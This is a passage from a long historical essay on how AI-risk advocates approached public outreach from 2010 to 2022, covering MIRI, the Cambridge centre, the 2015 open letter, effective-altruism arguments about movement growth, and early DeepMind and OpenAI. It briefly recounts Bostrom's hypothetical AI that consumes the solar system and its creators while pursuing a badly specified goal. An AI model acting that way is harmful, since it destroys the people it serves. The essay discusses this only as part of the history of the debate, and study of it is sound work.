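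The paperbacks provide the best evidence in the review because visits to the chapter where they end can be compared with visits to other chapters. The printed text stops in the middle of chapter 17, so anyone who wanted to continue would go to that chapter online. It received significantly more visits than any other chapter except the first ten and the newest, and Muehlhauser used this to estimate that the paperbacks brought in 100 to 400 readers a month. The upper figure looks too high, since 400 a month for a year would be 4,800 readers, or nearly two for every copy handed out. The comparison shows that people who were given the opening chapters kept reading, but not that they went on to help with AI risk.

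Muehlhauser knew that MIRI needed better measurements, but in MIRI's review of its operations he admitted to little progress on metrics or experiments in 2013, because executives had spent their time improving how the office ran. In the part of the series on strategic research, MIRI suggested surveying some of the people it hoped to influence. Such a survey could have included people who had heard the arguments and walked away, the group that multifoliaterose had worried about.

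### The figures promised for 2014

According to the outreach review, MIRI was gathering much more information on both kinds of outreach, which would take several months. Muehlhauser thought the new data might overturn his conclusions but would more likely adjust them slightly.

The closest thing to appear was a donor survey in MIRI's April 2014 fundraising review. Staff had asked nearly everyone who gave more than $3,000 in 2013 how they first came across the institute. Of about 35 who replied, 21 named Yudkowsky's posts on Overcoming Bias or LessWrong and four named the novel. Muehlhauser had reported the reverse order in January, but he was describing new contributors of all kinds, and large donors may well have discovered Yudkowsky before the novel existed.

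The survey supports his belief that Yudkowsky's writing brought in most of MIRI's supporters. It is less useful for separating indirect outreach from direct, because some of that writing was about AI. Yudkowsky's long debate with the economist Robin Hanson over how suddenly AI might overtake humanity first ran on Overcoming Bias, and MIRI counted it as direct outreach when reissuing it as an ebook in 2013. Like the January review, the survey left out everyone who had not donated.

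Donations rose by about 75 per cent in 2013, but this is weak evidence that the cut in outreach did no harm, because $525,000 of the total came from one new donor, Jed McCaleb, who gave it in a cryptocurrency. Without that gift, donations would have risen by 15 to 20 per cent. MIRI acknowledged that the sale of the Summit and the departure of CFAR make even this comparison doubtful.

By June, MIRI's *Our mid-2014 strategic plan* (2014) described the new focus as "tested and validated", citing progress in the research and the public success of the university groups. MIRI had heard that after that publicity and conversations with the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell, AI researchers were starting to ask what the technical agenda was and what their students could do. This is a reasonable argument for dividing the labour. The researchers' interest also suggests that direct presentations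 of AI risk could work on them when the speaker had the right standing, which is difficult to explain by inferential distance alone.

No comparison of the channels followed. MIRI's *2014 review* (2015) called the novel "a surprisingly effective outreach tool" but gave no figures, and reported that the ebook of the Sequences had been delayed until March 2015. MIRI did less outreach in 2014, as planned, and did not put communication ahead of research again until it returned to public outreach a decade later. It had one full-time technical researcher at the start of 2014 and four by March 2015. Public discussion of AI risk grew enormously during 2014, mostly through other people's efforts, as MIRI said.

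## University institutes and the 2015 open letter

On 25 November 2012, the University of Cambridge announced a proposal by the philosopher Huw Price, the astronomer Martin Rees and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn for a Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER). Tallinn was already a donor to the Singularity Institute. MIRI cited the press coverage that followed as an example of university prestige. Some LessWrong members had wanted a different speaker in 2010, and several emerged over the next few years.

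### The Cambridge launch

Price met Tallinn in 2011 and was startled that somebody so successful in the computer industry took AI risk seriously, according to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that Tallinn later helped to found. Tallinn told him that in pessimistic moments he thought an AI accident was more likely to kill him than cancer or heart disease. This claim is about as hard to believe as any that multifoliaterose had complained about, but Price was intrigued to hear it from someone with "his feet so firmly on the ground".

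Price admitted that such ideas could seem far-fetched, but he thought that serious researchers avoiding them for that reason would add to the danger. He wanted Cambridge to give them "academic respectability". He also said that the outcome needed study because nobody could predict it with certainty. A listener could therefore support the centre without believing that disaster was likely.

Cambridge's name brought the centre immediate attention, even before it opened. The Associated Press article *Cambridge to study technology's risk to humans* (2012) reported that the university planned to launch the centre the following year, and repeated the founders' comparison with animals that humans endanger by using up their resources. In *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge makes headlines* (2012), a LessWrong member who had not heard of the centre an hour earlier collected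 links to coverage by the BBC, The Register and other outlets.

Cambridge could attract reporters but not control the comparisons they made, and some of the coverage was less respectful. The Next Web's *Cambridge University announces research centre to study the risk of robots* (2012) described the researchers as planning, "believe it or not", to study robots taking over the world "Terminator style". *Mega-risks that could drive us to extinction* (Coghlan, 2012) included escaped robots alongside nuclear war, engineered plagues and climate change.

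### *Superintelligence* and the physicists

In an example from Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), somebody asks an AI to evaluate the Riemann hypothesis, an unproved mathematical conjecture. The AI turns the solar system into computing hardware, including the bodies of the people who wanted the answer. GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015) stressed that the machine in such examples does harm by pursuing exactly the flawed goal its designers gave it, not by misunderstanding anyone.

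The Singularity Institute had made much the same argument in 2010, but Karnofsky complained in 2012 that he could not find a clear statement of it. GiveWell now called the book the most detailed argument available for a particular risk from AI, and recommended it without endorsing all of it. In MIT Technology Review's *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, Allan Dafoe and the computer scientist Stuart Russell attributed the book's impact to its clear explanation. The Week's *Why top scientists are so worried about intelligent machines* reported that anxiety about AI soon came up at every technology conference.

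In spring 2014 Russell had joined three physicists, Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek, in writing a newspaper article, The Independent's *Stephen Hawking*. The article began with *Transcendence*, a film then in cinemas, and warned that dismissing highly intelligent machines as science fiction could be "our worst mistake in history". It repeated I. J. Good's argument about machines that improve themselves. The four wrote that humanity was preparing for AI roughly as if aliens had announced that they would arrive in a few decades and it had replied that it would leave the lights on. They also wrote that there was little serious research outside nonprofit institutes, and named MIRI as one of four examples. The University of Cambridge (2014) pointed out that Hawking, Tegmark and Russell were already advisers to the Cambridge centre.

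The article was no more cautious than the institute's 2010 overview. Russell and his co-authors had the standing to publish it in a national newspaper, but he was the only AI researcher among them, and critics soon used that against them.

The article also named the Future of Life Institute, a new volunteer-run nonprofit founded by Tegmark, Tallinn, Viktoriya Krakovna and two others. It held its launch event at MIT in May. The speakers included Tallinn, Wilczek and a Harvard geneticist, according to the Future of Life Institute (2014).

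### Who went to Puerto Rico

The new institute's first big project was a conference in San Juan from 2 to 5 January 2015. Its organisers designed it so that AI researchers could attend without seeming to join a cause. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015), nine of the scientific committee's 11 members came from AI, including Russell, Google's director of research Peter Norvig and the three founders of the AI company DeepMind. None came from MIRI or Bostrom's institute.

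The main sessions took up 15 hours over three days, and the programme opened with AI and the law, followed by economics. Only one three-hour session, late on the second afternoon, dealt directly with runaway self-improvement. It was called "Intelligence explosion: science or fiction?" The speakers were Bostrom, Tallinn, Elon Musk and the Cornell computer scientist Bart Selman. Yudkowsky sat on the panel afterwards, his only appearance on the programme. Michael Vassar and Luke Muehlhauser were in the audience. The organisers had included the Singularity Institute's people, but only as a small minority of the roughly 80 guests.

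The institute used the same approach at its next conference, held in Asilomar, California, in January 2017. The writer known on LessWrong as Yvain described the conference in *Notes From The Asilomar Conference On Beneficial AI* (2017), on Slate Star Codex. He joked that guests could tell their friends they had gone to hear about unemployed Go players, and had listened to Musk on superintelligence only because they happened to be in the area.

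No journalists attended the Puerto Rico meeting, and nobody could share a participant's remarks without permission. Popular Science's *An Open Letter To Everyone Tricked Into Fearing Artificial Intelligence* (2015) reported that the organisers had planned the meeting for at least six months without alerting the media. For some time afterwards, they would not release a full guest list. These rules protected people who feared for their reputations, but they also left reporters with only the text to go on when the institute published its letter a week later, unless they telephoned someone.

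### What the letter left out

The institute released the letter on 11 January. CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015) listed more than 70 signatories that day, including all three CSER founders. Nearly 7,000 people had signed by the time AI Magazine reprinted *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), and the count on the Future of Life Institute's publication of the same title (2015) later reached 11,251. The signers included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, three leading neural network researchers, as well as Hawking, Musk and Yudkowsky.

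One passage in the letter comes almost word for word from the 2014 newspaper article. Both texts describe civilisation as "a product of human intelligence" and look forward to what AI might add. The article then says that success in creating AI might be the last event in human history, but the letter says that researchers should learn to reap the benefits "while avoiding potential pitfalls". The letter also drops war from the list of evils that AI might eradicate, keeping disease and poverty.

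The letter also avoids nearly everything that people had objected to in 2010:

| Claim criticised in 2010 | Nearest equivalent in the 2015 letter |
|---|---|
| Yudkowsky and a named successor are responsible for seeing the planet through to safety | Nobody singled out; the work needs many disciplines |
| People will build human-level AI within the century | "AI research is progressing steadily", with no date |
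| A superintelligence could destroy humanity | "Potential pitfalls" |
| A small team should build a Friendly AI | Research directions for existing academic fields |
| Donors should fund the Singularity Institute | No request for money |

Donating to the Singularity Institute had made sense only to someone who accepted four unfamiliar claims about self-improving machines. To sign the 2015 open letter, a researcher needed to believe only that AI was becoming powerful and that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do", which no engineer is likely to dispute.

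The organisers openly discussed the stranger concern, losing control of AI systems, in a longer document on research priorities attached to the letter. AFP's *Scientists urge artificial intelligence safety focus* (2015) mentioned it after autonomous weapons and the liabilities of driverless cars. This arrangement resembles multifoliaterose's 2010 recommendation to put the reasons first and volunteer less.

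The open letter's weakness was that nobody could tell what a signature meant. Selman had helped write both documents, yet he told Popular Science that an AI takeover was "not that big of a worry for us". He thought a few people should study it, much as theoretical physicists might calculate the effects of a cosmic cataclysm. He worried more about systems that achieve a goal in ways their designers did not expect, such as a mortgage company's program that breaks privacy law by digging too deep into an applicant's data.

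GiveWell, which had sent people to the conference, was also unsure whether the signers thought loss of control deserved research. If they did, GiveWell wrote, that was a reason to take the problem more seriously. If they did not, it reasoned, they had signed without much thought, which was also concerning because the people best placed to examine the danger were neglecting it. GiveWell did not account for people like Selman, who had considered the danger and judged it remote.

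### Musk's ten million dollars

On 15 January Musk announced that he would give the institute $10 million for research grants. He explained, "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important," and said he agreed with them. Kumar (2015), in *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial*, also attributed the gift to this agreement among researchers. Musk's fears must have predated the letter, however. He had been an adviser to the Cambridge centre before the conference, and The New York Times (2018) described a dinner in November 2014 at which Facebook's Mark Zuckerberg and his colleagues tried to talk him out of his fears. The letter more plausibly gave Musk a respectable way to donate the money.

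Nearly 300 teams applied for the first round of grants. In July the institute chose 37 of them to share about $7 million. Open Philanthropy, a funder that grew out of GiveWell, provided $1,186,000 of that. The average grant was about $190,000, and the round was about seven times the annual budget of MIRI or of Bostrom's institute.

MIRI received one grant, for work on aligning superintelligent systems with human values. Other projects covered machines that learn what people want by watching them, programs that explain their decisions, human control of weapons, and the economic effects of AI. Tom Dietterich, president of the main American association of AI researchers, won a grant to study how a learning system can notice that it is failing to cope with a new situation. Established scientists now had a professional reason to work on the subject, which the Singularity Institute had never been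 able to offer them. The meeting may also have contributed to the founding of the AI company OpenAI that December, since Musk and another guest, Ilya Sutskever, were among its founders.

### Robots in the headlines

The day after the institute released its mild letter, CNET published Statt (2015), *Artificial Intelligence Experts Sign Open Letter to Protect Mankind From Machines*. The story began with a "sociopathic supercomputer that could enslave mankind", though it described this threat as decades away. The Christian Science Monitor covered the donation in *Elon Musk spends $10 million to stop robot uprising* (2015).

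Popular Science called the letter "a pretty bloodless affair" and accused other journalists of lying about it. CNET and the BBC had quoted nobody who helped to write it and had instead used old remarks by Musk and Hawking, whom the magazine described as the collective voice of AI panic. Krakovna told the magazine she was alarmed that reporters had focused on superintelligence, when the institute had wanted to show that AI researchers were responsible people. Tegmark complained in *Let's Get Prepared!* (2015) that many journalists seemed unable to write about AI "without a picture of a gun-toting robot".

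The organisers were partly responsible for the distorted coverage. They had invited Musk to speak and put Hawking's name on the letter, and both men had recently said in public that AI might end the human race. The letter's guarded wording could not make reporters forget those statements. AFP's sober report shows that the distortion was not inevitable, but journalists in a hurry had the two men's better-known warnings to hand.

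Popular Science had presented the institute as feeling no particular urgency about superintelligence. Within days, after Musk's announcement, it added an update admitting that it had "underplayed" the institute's interest. Jordan had feared in 2010 that mild wording would look like image-polishing to anyone who found the stronger statements behind it. The Popular Science reporter, who had defended the letter as harmless, did not accuse anyone of this, but he felt obliged to correct his article.

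The institute soon put more effort into its dealings with the press. In June it held a media dinner in San Francisco, with Russell and Sutskever among the speakers, and it announced its grants in the week that *Terminator Genisys* opened. Tegmark used the occasion to say that the danger of the Terminator scenario was "that it distracts from the real issues". By the end of the year the institute had accepted at least the amount of coverage it received in January. *2015* (Conn, 2015) reviewed the institute's successes and listed CNET and the BBC among the outlets whose attention it felt honoured to have received.

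### "Overpopulation on Mars"

The publicity also irritated researchers who had not been persuaded. Andrew Ng, chief scientist at the Chinese internet company Baidu, told an interviewer for Splinter's *The case against killer robots* that he saw no "realistic path" from the technology he worked on to the dangers that Musk and Hawking described. At a San Francisco conference in March 2016, he repeated a comparison he became known for: "Worrying about killer robots today is like worrying about overpopulation on Mars." Higginbotham (2016) reported in *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job* that Ng was worried about unemployment instead.

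The comparison was funny and easy to remember, and it made the concern sound premature without requiring Ng to show that it was wrong. He still took part in a symposium in December 2015 that members of the Future of Life Institute helped to organise. The Future of Life Institute (2015) reported that he had changed the comparison to overpopulation on Alpha Centauri.

Tegmark had already replied to the general objection, writing that most of the AI researchers in Puerto Rico put the chance of human-level machines within their lifetimes above 50 per cent, so it was foolish to treat the possibility as science fiction. These researchers were guests at a conference on AI safety and probably not typical. The World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (2014) cites better evidence, a survey in which the most-cited living AI scientists strongly expected such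 machines this century but thought the date very hard to predict. Ng could have accepted both findings and still thought it too early to do anything useful.

Russell complained that critics attacked the wrong argument. They discussed conscious machines with hostile emotions, but he was concerned about a machine that faithfully pursues a badly specified objective. GiveWell had looked for good arguments against preparing for the risk, including by approaching senior computer scientists, and agreed with him. In April 2015 Russell, Tegmark and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft went on the radio programme *Science Friday* to stress how much researchers had in common. Galef (2015), in *Russell, Horvitz, and Tegmark on Science Friday*, writes that reporters had sometimes set Horvitz against Bill Gates, who was worried about superintelligence, and that Horvitz said the supposed disagreement was overblown.

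Russell and Oren Etzioni, head of the Allen Institute for AI, both signed the 2015 letter, but they later disagreed about whether AI researchers saw superintelligent AI as a threat. In 2016 Etzioni published an article headed "No, Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI is a Threat to Humanity", based on his own survey of AI researchers. Dafoe and Russell replied that he had designed the survey poorly and misinterpreted it, and that its results resembled those of the earlier survey Bostrom had relied on. The Future of Humanity Institute reported that Etzioni apologised.

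### Speaker, message and progress in AI

The speakers, the message and AI itself had all changed since 2010, so the thousands of signatures do not show which change mattered most. Some narrower comparisons help show how much each one mattered.

The most useful case is LeCun, who ran Facebook's AI laboratory and was at the November 2014 dinner where his side tried to convince Musk that he was wrong about the danger. Two months later, he and Musk signed the same letter. AI had hardly advanced in the meantime, and there is no sign that LeCun had come to share Musk's opinion. The obvious difference is the wording, since Musk had talked about machines turning against people and the letter was about robust and beneficial systems. Etzioni's signature supports the same explanation. The milder message therefore probably accounts for much of the support among AI researchers, though they were also supporting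 a milder position.

Professional standing alone had not been enough to draw attention to the risks before. Horvitz and Selman led a panel on the long-term future of AI for the same American association in 2008 and 2009, and both later helped to organise the Puerto Rico conference. Yet GiveWell found that mainstream computer scientists had paid the risks little attention until the letter. The comparison is loose, because the earlier panel came before Bostrom's book and was not followed by millions of dollars in grants.

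The best evidence that respected speakers did make a difference comes from Asilomar. According to Slate Star Codex, one of the most popular talks there was about "breaking the taboo" on AI safety. The speaker described a postdoctoral researcher who hid his study of the subject from his professor, then discovered that the professor was secretly studying it too. Both already believed the problem was real, but they needed reassurance that other people would not think less of them, and they could get it from seeing famous colleagues applaud. The story is second-hand and suspiciously neat, but it fits multifoliaterose's claim that people avoid a subject for fear of being associated with it.

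Yvain thought the 2017 conference had made everyone believe that everyone else valued the research, "in a way not entirely constrained by whether any such agreement actually existed". If so, respected speakers can make a subject safe to work on before convincing many people that it is important. Conn claimed that few AI researchers thought about safety before Puerto Rico and that essentially all the guests had signed the open letter by the end, but this doesn't show how many were convinced, because nobody had asked the guests the same questions before and after.

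Later events suggest that much depended on progress in AI. In March 2023, after chatbots had become famous, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter in which it accused AI laboratories of an "out-of-control race" and called for a pause. Anthony Aguirre, a founder of the institute who helped draft the letter, remembered the mood of 2015 as positive and collegial, according to Magzter's *To Fear AI, or Not, That Is the Question*. In May 2023, Hinton, Bengio and DeepMind's Demis Hassabis, who had all signed the 2015 letter, signed a statement that explicitly mentioned extinction. They were just as eminent in 2015, so their standing can't explain why they waited eight years to do so. The institute's 2025 call for a ban on developing superintelligence has collected 134,015 signatures, about 12 times as many as the 2015 letter.

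## Advice against mass outreach, 2015 to 2022

Newspapers turned the mild open letter of 2015 into a story about killer robots. AI became far better known over the next seven years, but many of those most worried about it continued to avoid the mass media. Much of their reasoning came from the effective altruism movement, whose members were deciding how fast it should grow. People who worked on AI risk also feared that talking about powerful machines would encourage someone to build them.

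### How soon people hear of an idea, and how favourably

Four months after the letter, the Oxford mathematician Owen Cotton-Barratt made the most precise argument in *How valuable is movement growth?* (2015). He describes people by two quantities: awareness, which is how much they know about a movement, and inclination, which is how favourably they regard it or would regard it if they knew more. People high in both make up the movement. Those who know a lot about it and dislike it are its opponents, and they can worsen other people's opinions of it.

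He compared two ways of influencing the public. What he called publicity, such as a widely reported stunt, mainly raises awareness. Advocacy reaches fewer people, and its main effect is to make them more favourably inclined. His example of advocacy was a persuasive newspaper opinion piece, so he did not object to newspapers as such.

Cotton-Barratt thought that nearly everyone eventually hears of most large movements, and that opinion on them is divided. How favourably people first hear of such a cause matters more than how soon, because their opinion determines how many supporters it ends up with. If a movement would instead reach the same size whatever anyone did, publicity would usually be the better choice, because it would get the movement there sooner.

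His example is a movement of 10,000 people that gains ten a day and will eventually reach a million. A controversial stunt would bring in 300 people at once, which is a month's growth, but would permanently put off 1 per cent of potential supporters. That loss is only 100 people at the movement's present size, which makes the stunt look worthwhile, but it grows to 10,000 at full size. Bringing all future growth forward by a month adds about 80,000 person-years of work (990,000 people for a month), but the movement loses 200,000 person-years over 20 years at full size, more than twice what it gains.

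Multifoliaterose had worried in 2010 about remarks that repelled more people than they attracted. In Cotton-Barratt's example, the stunt at first attracts three times as many people as it repels, but it still does harm because most of the people it will put off have not yet heard of the movement.

Small differences in attitude can also have large effects when only enthusiasts join. Cotton-Barratt imagined a billion people whose inclinations follow a bell curve. If only those at least 3.8 standard deviations above average take part, the movement has 72,000 members. Lowering the threshold to 3.7 adds another 35,000.

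The argument's weak point is its assumption that a bad impression lasts. If the impression wore off within five years of the movement reaching full size, the stunt would be the better choice. Cotton-Barratt listed how quickly attitudes fade among the questions he could not answer, and he said that his numerical estimates for effective altruism were "basically pulled out of my head". In a foreword added in 2017, he wrote that he had also overlooked the difficulty of coordinating a large movement, and that for some problems the ideal community might be quite small. In 2010, Yudkowsky had similarly preferred a few good allies to many lukewarm ones.

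Cotton-Barratt thought a shortage of credible work was holding back public attention to existential risk. He recommended choosing projects that showed there was something useful to do, even if other projects would reduce the risk more in the short term. The Singularity Institute's critics had asked for much the same in 2012.

### What survives retelling

The Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity that supports the movement, added a second argument in 2017. Some of its leaders had told the press about "earning to give", which means taking a well-paid job in order to donate much of the salary. The full case for doing so depends on who would otherwise take the job, what the person is good at and what else they could do. Headlines such as "Join Wall Street. Save the world." left out these considerations.

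The centre used the word fidelity for how much of an idea's detail survives when it passes from one person to another. Four things determine it:

- breadth, or how many ideas the speaker can cover
- depth, or how much detail each idea gets
- environment, or whether the setting makes people willing to change their minds
- feedback, or whether the speaker can find out what people have misunderstood and adjust

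A heated political argument on Twitter does badly on all four, while a long private conversation does well but reaches only one person. The centre therefore moved away from the mass media and towards books, podcasts, conferences and local groups. The Centre for Effective Altruism's *Models of Community Building* draws from Cotton-Barratt the lesson to increase awareness and inclination together, "rather than awareness alone".

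The case for AI risk has several unfamiliar steps, and coverage of the 2015 letter had already shown how easily reporters leave them out. But some misunderstandings do more harm than others. A reader who thinks the danger is hostile robots may still want the government to supervise AI companies, but a student who thinks so is likely to choose the wrong research problem. Explaining the argument accurately therefore matters more for recruiting researchers than for winning general support.

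Avoiding a channel also does nothing to improve what other people say there. *Why we're getting the fidelity model wrong* criticises how the movement applied the idea but accepts that Twitter is particularly bad for nuanced debate.

### Decisions that are hard to undo

In *Hard-to-reverse decisions destroy option value* (2017), Stefan Schubert and Ben Garfinkel of the Centre for Effective Altruism argued that a movement can stay small now and grow later, but cannot return to obscurity once it is famous. They listed growing large and making the movement's brand explicitly political as decisions that may be difficult to reverse. They argued that there is often reason to avoid or delay such decisions when people are very unsure what will happen.

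Suppose, with invented numbers, that a publicity campaign has a 60 per cent chance of doing 10 units of good and a 40 per cent chance of doing 10 units of harm. Launching it now does 2 units of good on average. Waiting to learn whether it would help, and launching only if it would, does 6 on average. Waiting is better unless the delay removes more than two-thirds of the benefit.

The calculation assumes that somebody will find the answer in the meantime and that the opportunity will still be there. According to *Adding important nuances to preserve option value arguments*, people in the movement often made the second assumption explicitly. They reasoned that an irreversible step should wait if it can be taken later, even if taking it now would be right if this were the only chance. For AI, both assumptions are doubtful. Once a society depends on a technology, it may be harder to persuade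 to restrict it, and other people may already have formed the public's first impression.

### Does talking about AI speed it up?

Warnings about AI might do harm even when listeners understand and believe them. A speaker who explains why a machine could take over the world also explains how powerful its owner might become. Some listeners may then want to build one, or to build a safe one before somebody careless builds theirs. DeepMind and OpenAI are the best-known examples of this.

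Demis Hassabis spoke at the Singularity Summit in August 2010, the same month that LessWrong users were arguing about the institute's public relations. He talked about how neuroscience could help people build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine able to do any intellectual task a human can. According to Hodson's *DeepMind and Google*, he had spent a year trying to get an invitation, and the lecture was a pretext for reaching Peter Thiel, who funded the conference. Metz, Weise and colleagues (2023) write in *Ego, fear and money* that Yudkowsky introduced the two men. Hassabis met Thiel at a party in Thiel's San Francisco house, where he planned to get Thiel's attention by talking about chess. Thiel contributed £1.4 million of the £2 million DeepMind raised.

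The institute's conference and its founder therefore helped DeepMind find its first major investor. But Thiel does not seem to have invested out of fear. Hodson reports that Thiel said at the 2009 Summit that his biggest worry was that the Singularity would take too long to arrive. Hassabis did not get his ambition from the institute's warnings either. In 1997 he told a Japanese board-game master that he would one day build a program to beat the best human Go player, and he later took a doctorate in neuroscience to prepare for work on AI. He was determined enough that he might have found the money elsewhere, though Metz and colleagues point out that few people were interested in AI in 2010.

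Fear had more to do with the founding of OpenAI. About two years after the Summit, Hassabis had lunch with Elon Musk, who said he planned to colonise Mars as a refuge from dangers on Earth. Hassabis replied that this would work as long as superintelligent machines did not follow the colonists there. Musk had not thought of that, and soon invested in DeepMind to be closer to the technology. In July 2015 Musk argued about AI with Google's Larry Page at a birthday party, and Page called him a "specieist" for favouring humans over digital life. A few weeks later Musk had dinner with Sam Altman and several researchers, and the meeting led to the founding of OpenAI that year.

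Musk repeated the story under oath in April 2026, in a lawsuit accusing OpenAI of betraying its founding purpose. "The reason OpenAI exists is because Larry Page called me a 'speciesist'," he said, according to Dawn's *Musk says OpenAI owes its takeoff to his connections*. He said he had wanted an open-source nonprofit, the opposite of Google.

Musk had an obvious interest in telling it that way. Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026) reports that he told the court AI had to be kept from people trying to make money out of it, then acknowledged that his own AI company was for-profit. Altman testified that Musk had wanted control of OpenAI, according to DW (2026). Metz and colleagues report that Musk was angry at losing his influence over DeepMind when Google bought it. The jury sided with OpenAI, as KTVU's *Live updates* reported, but the verdict does not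 establish why the founders acted in 2015.

Fear was probably a real motive, even if the quarrel at the party mattered less than Musk said. Six months before the quarrel, he had promised $10 million for safety research. According to pretrial evidence reported by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), he and Altman agreed in 2015 to build AI more safely than Google and Facebook. The institute's ideas also reached Altman, who credited Yudkowsky as "critical in the decision" to start OpenAI, according to The Spectator's *The end is nigh*. In 2021, about 15 people who had left OpenAI founded Anthropic to build AI under tighter controls.

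These cases show that people who take the danger seriously sometimes respond by building AI themselves. But they don't show that the warnings made AI arrive sooner overall, because other companies were already competing. In 2012 Geoffrey Hinton and two of his students trained a neural network that recognised objects with surprising accuracy. They then auctioned their services, and Google outbid Baidu and Microsoft with $44 million. The bidders were drawn by a program that worked, and would presumably have wanted it if nobody had ever mentioned extinction. Counting the companies that alarmed people founded also leaves out those who heard the same warnings and decided not to work on AI, and nobody can count them.

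The cases are even weaker evidence against mass outreach, because Hassabis reached Thiel through a specialist conference and an introduction, and alarmed Musk over lunch. Cotton-Barratt had advised winning over influential people early, and the centre preferred long conversations to the mass media. The early history of DeepMind and OpenAI is therefore a warning about the kind of outreach that cautious people recommended, at least when the listener can afford to start a laboratory.

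### MIRI keeps its research private

By 2018 MIRI was worried that its own research might help people build dangerous machines. In *2018 update*, Nate Soares (2018) announced that most of MIRI's results would be "nondisclosed-by-default". Staff would keep a result internal unless they explicitly decided to release it, usually because they expected a specific benefit to safety.

Soares, who led MIRI, described its work as deconfusion, which meant trying to make concepts such as "optimization" clear enough for people to reason about them without talking nonsense. He could not predict what else a clearer concept might make possible. It might resemble interval arithmetic, a way of calculating that tracks rounding errors but does not speed up other programs. He thought MIRI should share a result like that widely. Or it might resemble probability theory, which cannot sort photographs of cats by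 itself but was central to the discovery of machine learning. Because the consequences could take years to appear, he favoured long delays before publication.

He also thought secrecy would help the researchers. Some of them avoided new ideas because they had not checked whether the ideas were dangerous, and they reported thinking more freely at retreats where everyone knew that nothing would be shared outside the group. Explaining half-formed work to outsiders took time and, he thought, did them little good. He compared such work to the notebooks of the physicist Michael Faraday, which contained hundreds of pages of observations that James Clerk Maxwell later expressed in three lines.

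The policy covered technical results, so it did not stop anyone from warning the public. Soares gave separate reasons for leaving outreach to others. He believed that most work motivated by concern about AGI already went into influence, persuasion and building the field, and that MIRI was better at research. He also argued that machine learning scientists had started to take AI risk seriously only after its advocates had clarified their ideas, because good scientists "can smell nonsense". On this view, the institute's early trouble came more from muddled arguments than from strange ones. However, his example of clear thinking spreading was Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, which came out while AI was improving quickly, so it is hard to know how much the clarity mattered.

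He expected substantial drawbacks. MIRI would find it harder to recruit researchers, get outside criticism and collaborate with people working on the same problems, and donors would have less evidence that its work deserved support. Leaving donors unsatisfied was less of a problem for MIRI in 2018, because money had become less of a constraint and other organisations had taken on more of the outreach since the Puerto Rico conference.

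### Too little time for patience

Cotton-Barratt's stunt does harm only in the long run. If the movement kept growing by the same percentage each year, it would take nearly 13 years to reach a million people, and it would be another five to eight years before the losses outweighed the gains. Anyone who thought in 2015 that the important decisions about AI would be over by the early 2030s should therefore have preferred the stunt. Cotton-Barratt allowed for this, writing that awareness should come first when early work is much more valuable than later work. To apply his conclusion to AI, his followers needed a view on how soon AI would arrive.

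Soares was in a hurry but drew the opposite conclusion, and wanted MIRI to spend its limited time on research. That makes sense if the missing piece is a technical solution. Urgency does not automatically favour publicity in politics either, because opponents can block a law long before the movement reaches its full size. Cotton-Barratt thought avoiding enemies was particularly important for causes that depend on policy.

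A second criticism is that a movement can't keep a subject obscure by staying quiet about it. Musk and Stephen Hawking had already put AI risk in the newspapers by 2015, and OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT, released in late 2022, had 100 million weekly users by December 2023. Cotton-Barratt had noted that when outside events such as the spread of a new technology drive a movement's growth, recruiting people early achieves much less, although changing their eventual views can still matter a great deal. The defenders were therefore right that attention would come without stunts, but by the same reasoning the movement should have worked hard on advocacy beforehand. Avoiding the media altogether left reporters, companies and film-makers to shape the public's first impression.

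### Katja Grace's challenge

In December 2022, weeks after the release of ChatGPT, Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts criticised the habit of dismissing political and public action without thinking about it. In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Grace (2022) wrote that people around her had spent a decade and a half trying to design a perfectly good superintelligence, yet considered it hopelessly ambitious to persuade others not to build a dangerous one. She saw this as a double standard, and thought that if Yudkowsky had treated technical obstacles the same way in 2005, he would have given up.

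She answered the charge that restraint was hopeless with examples of valuable technologies that people had slowed down out of caution, including nuclear power, human cloning and gene drives. US regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection was killing 500,000 people a year worldwide. She also wrote that restraint did not always need a treaty, since people around the world eat hardly any sand simply because they know it would be bad for them.

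She answered the fear of losing a race with a game. Each of two players can give up 1 unit to build AI. If either builds, there is a 50 per cent chance of a disaster in which each loses 10. If they survive and only one has built, the builder takes 10 units from the other. Building alone is worth −1 on average, so a player whose rival holds back should hold back too. If the rival builds, doing nothing is worth −10 and building is worth −6, so the player should build. Each should do whatever the other does, so the choice depends on what each believes about the danger and the other's plans.

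The result depends on the chance of disaster. If that chance is below 45 per cent and the other numbers are unchanged, a player should build even if the rival holds back. Grace cited a survey in which the median machine learning researcher put the chance of human extinction from AI at 5 to 10 per cent. At 10 per cent, mutual restraint is stable only if the players consider the disaster at least eight times as bad as losing to a rival. Many people would consider extinction far worse than that, but a government that disagreed would race. Grace acknowledged that she had made the numbers up, and claimed only that it was far from obvious that anyone should race.

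She also disputed the belief that ordinary people could not follow the argument. She remembered having no trouble discussing AI risk with strangers. A make-up artist gave her a long rant about its dangers, and a driver in Santiago excitedly agreed with her. She guessed that the sceptics who could not be persuaded were mostly intellectuals close to the AI risk community, particularly on Twitter. This would fit multifoliaterose's experience with mathematics students, but her evidence was no better than his, since a driver loses nothing by agreeing with a passenger and may never think about the subject again.

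Grace's most direct reply to the fidelity model was that slowing a technology takes less understanding than building it well. She argued that public dislike had seriously hampered genetic engineering even though few people knew how it worked, and that poorly informed regulation slows things down every day. A crude message may therefore be good enough if the aim is general caution, but not if it obstructs harmless uses while leaving the most dangerous research alone. Grace only tentatively expected poorly aimed efforts to slow AI on balance.

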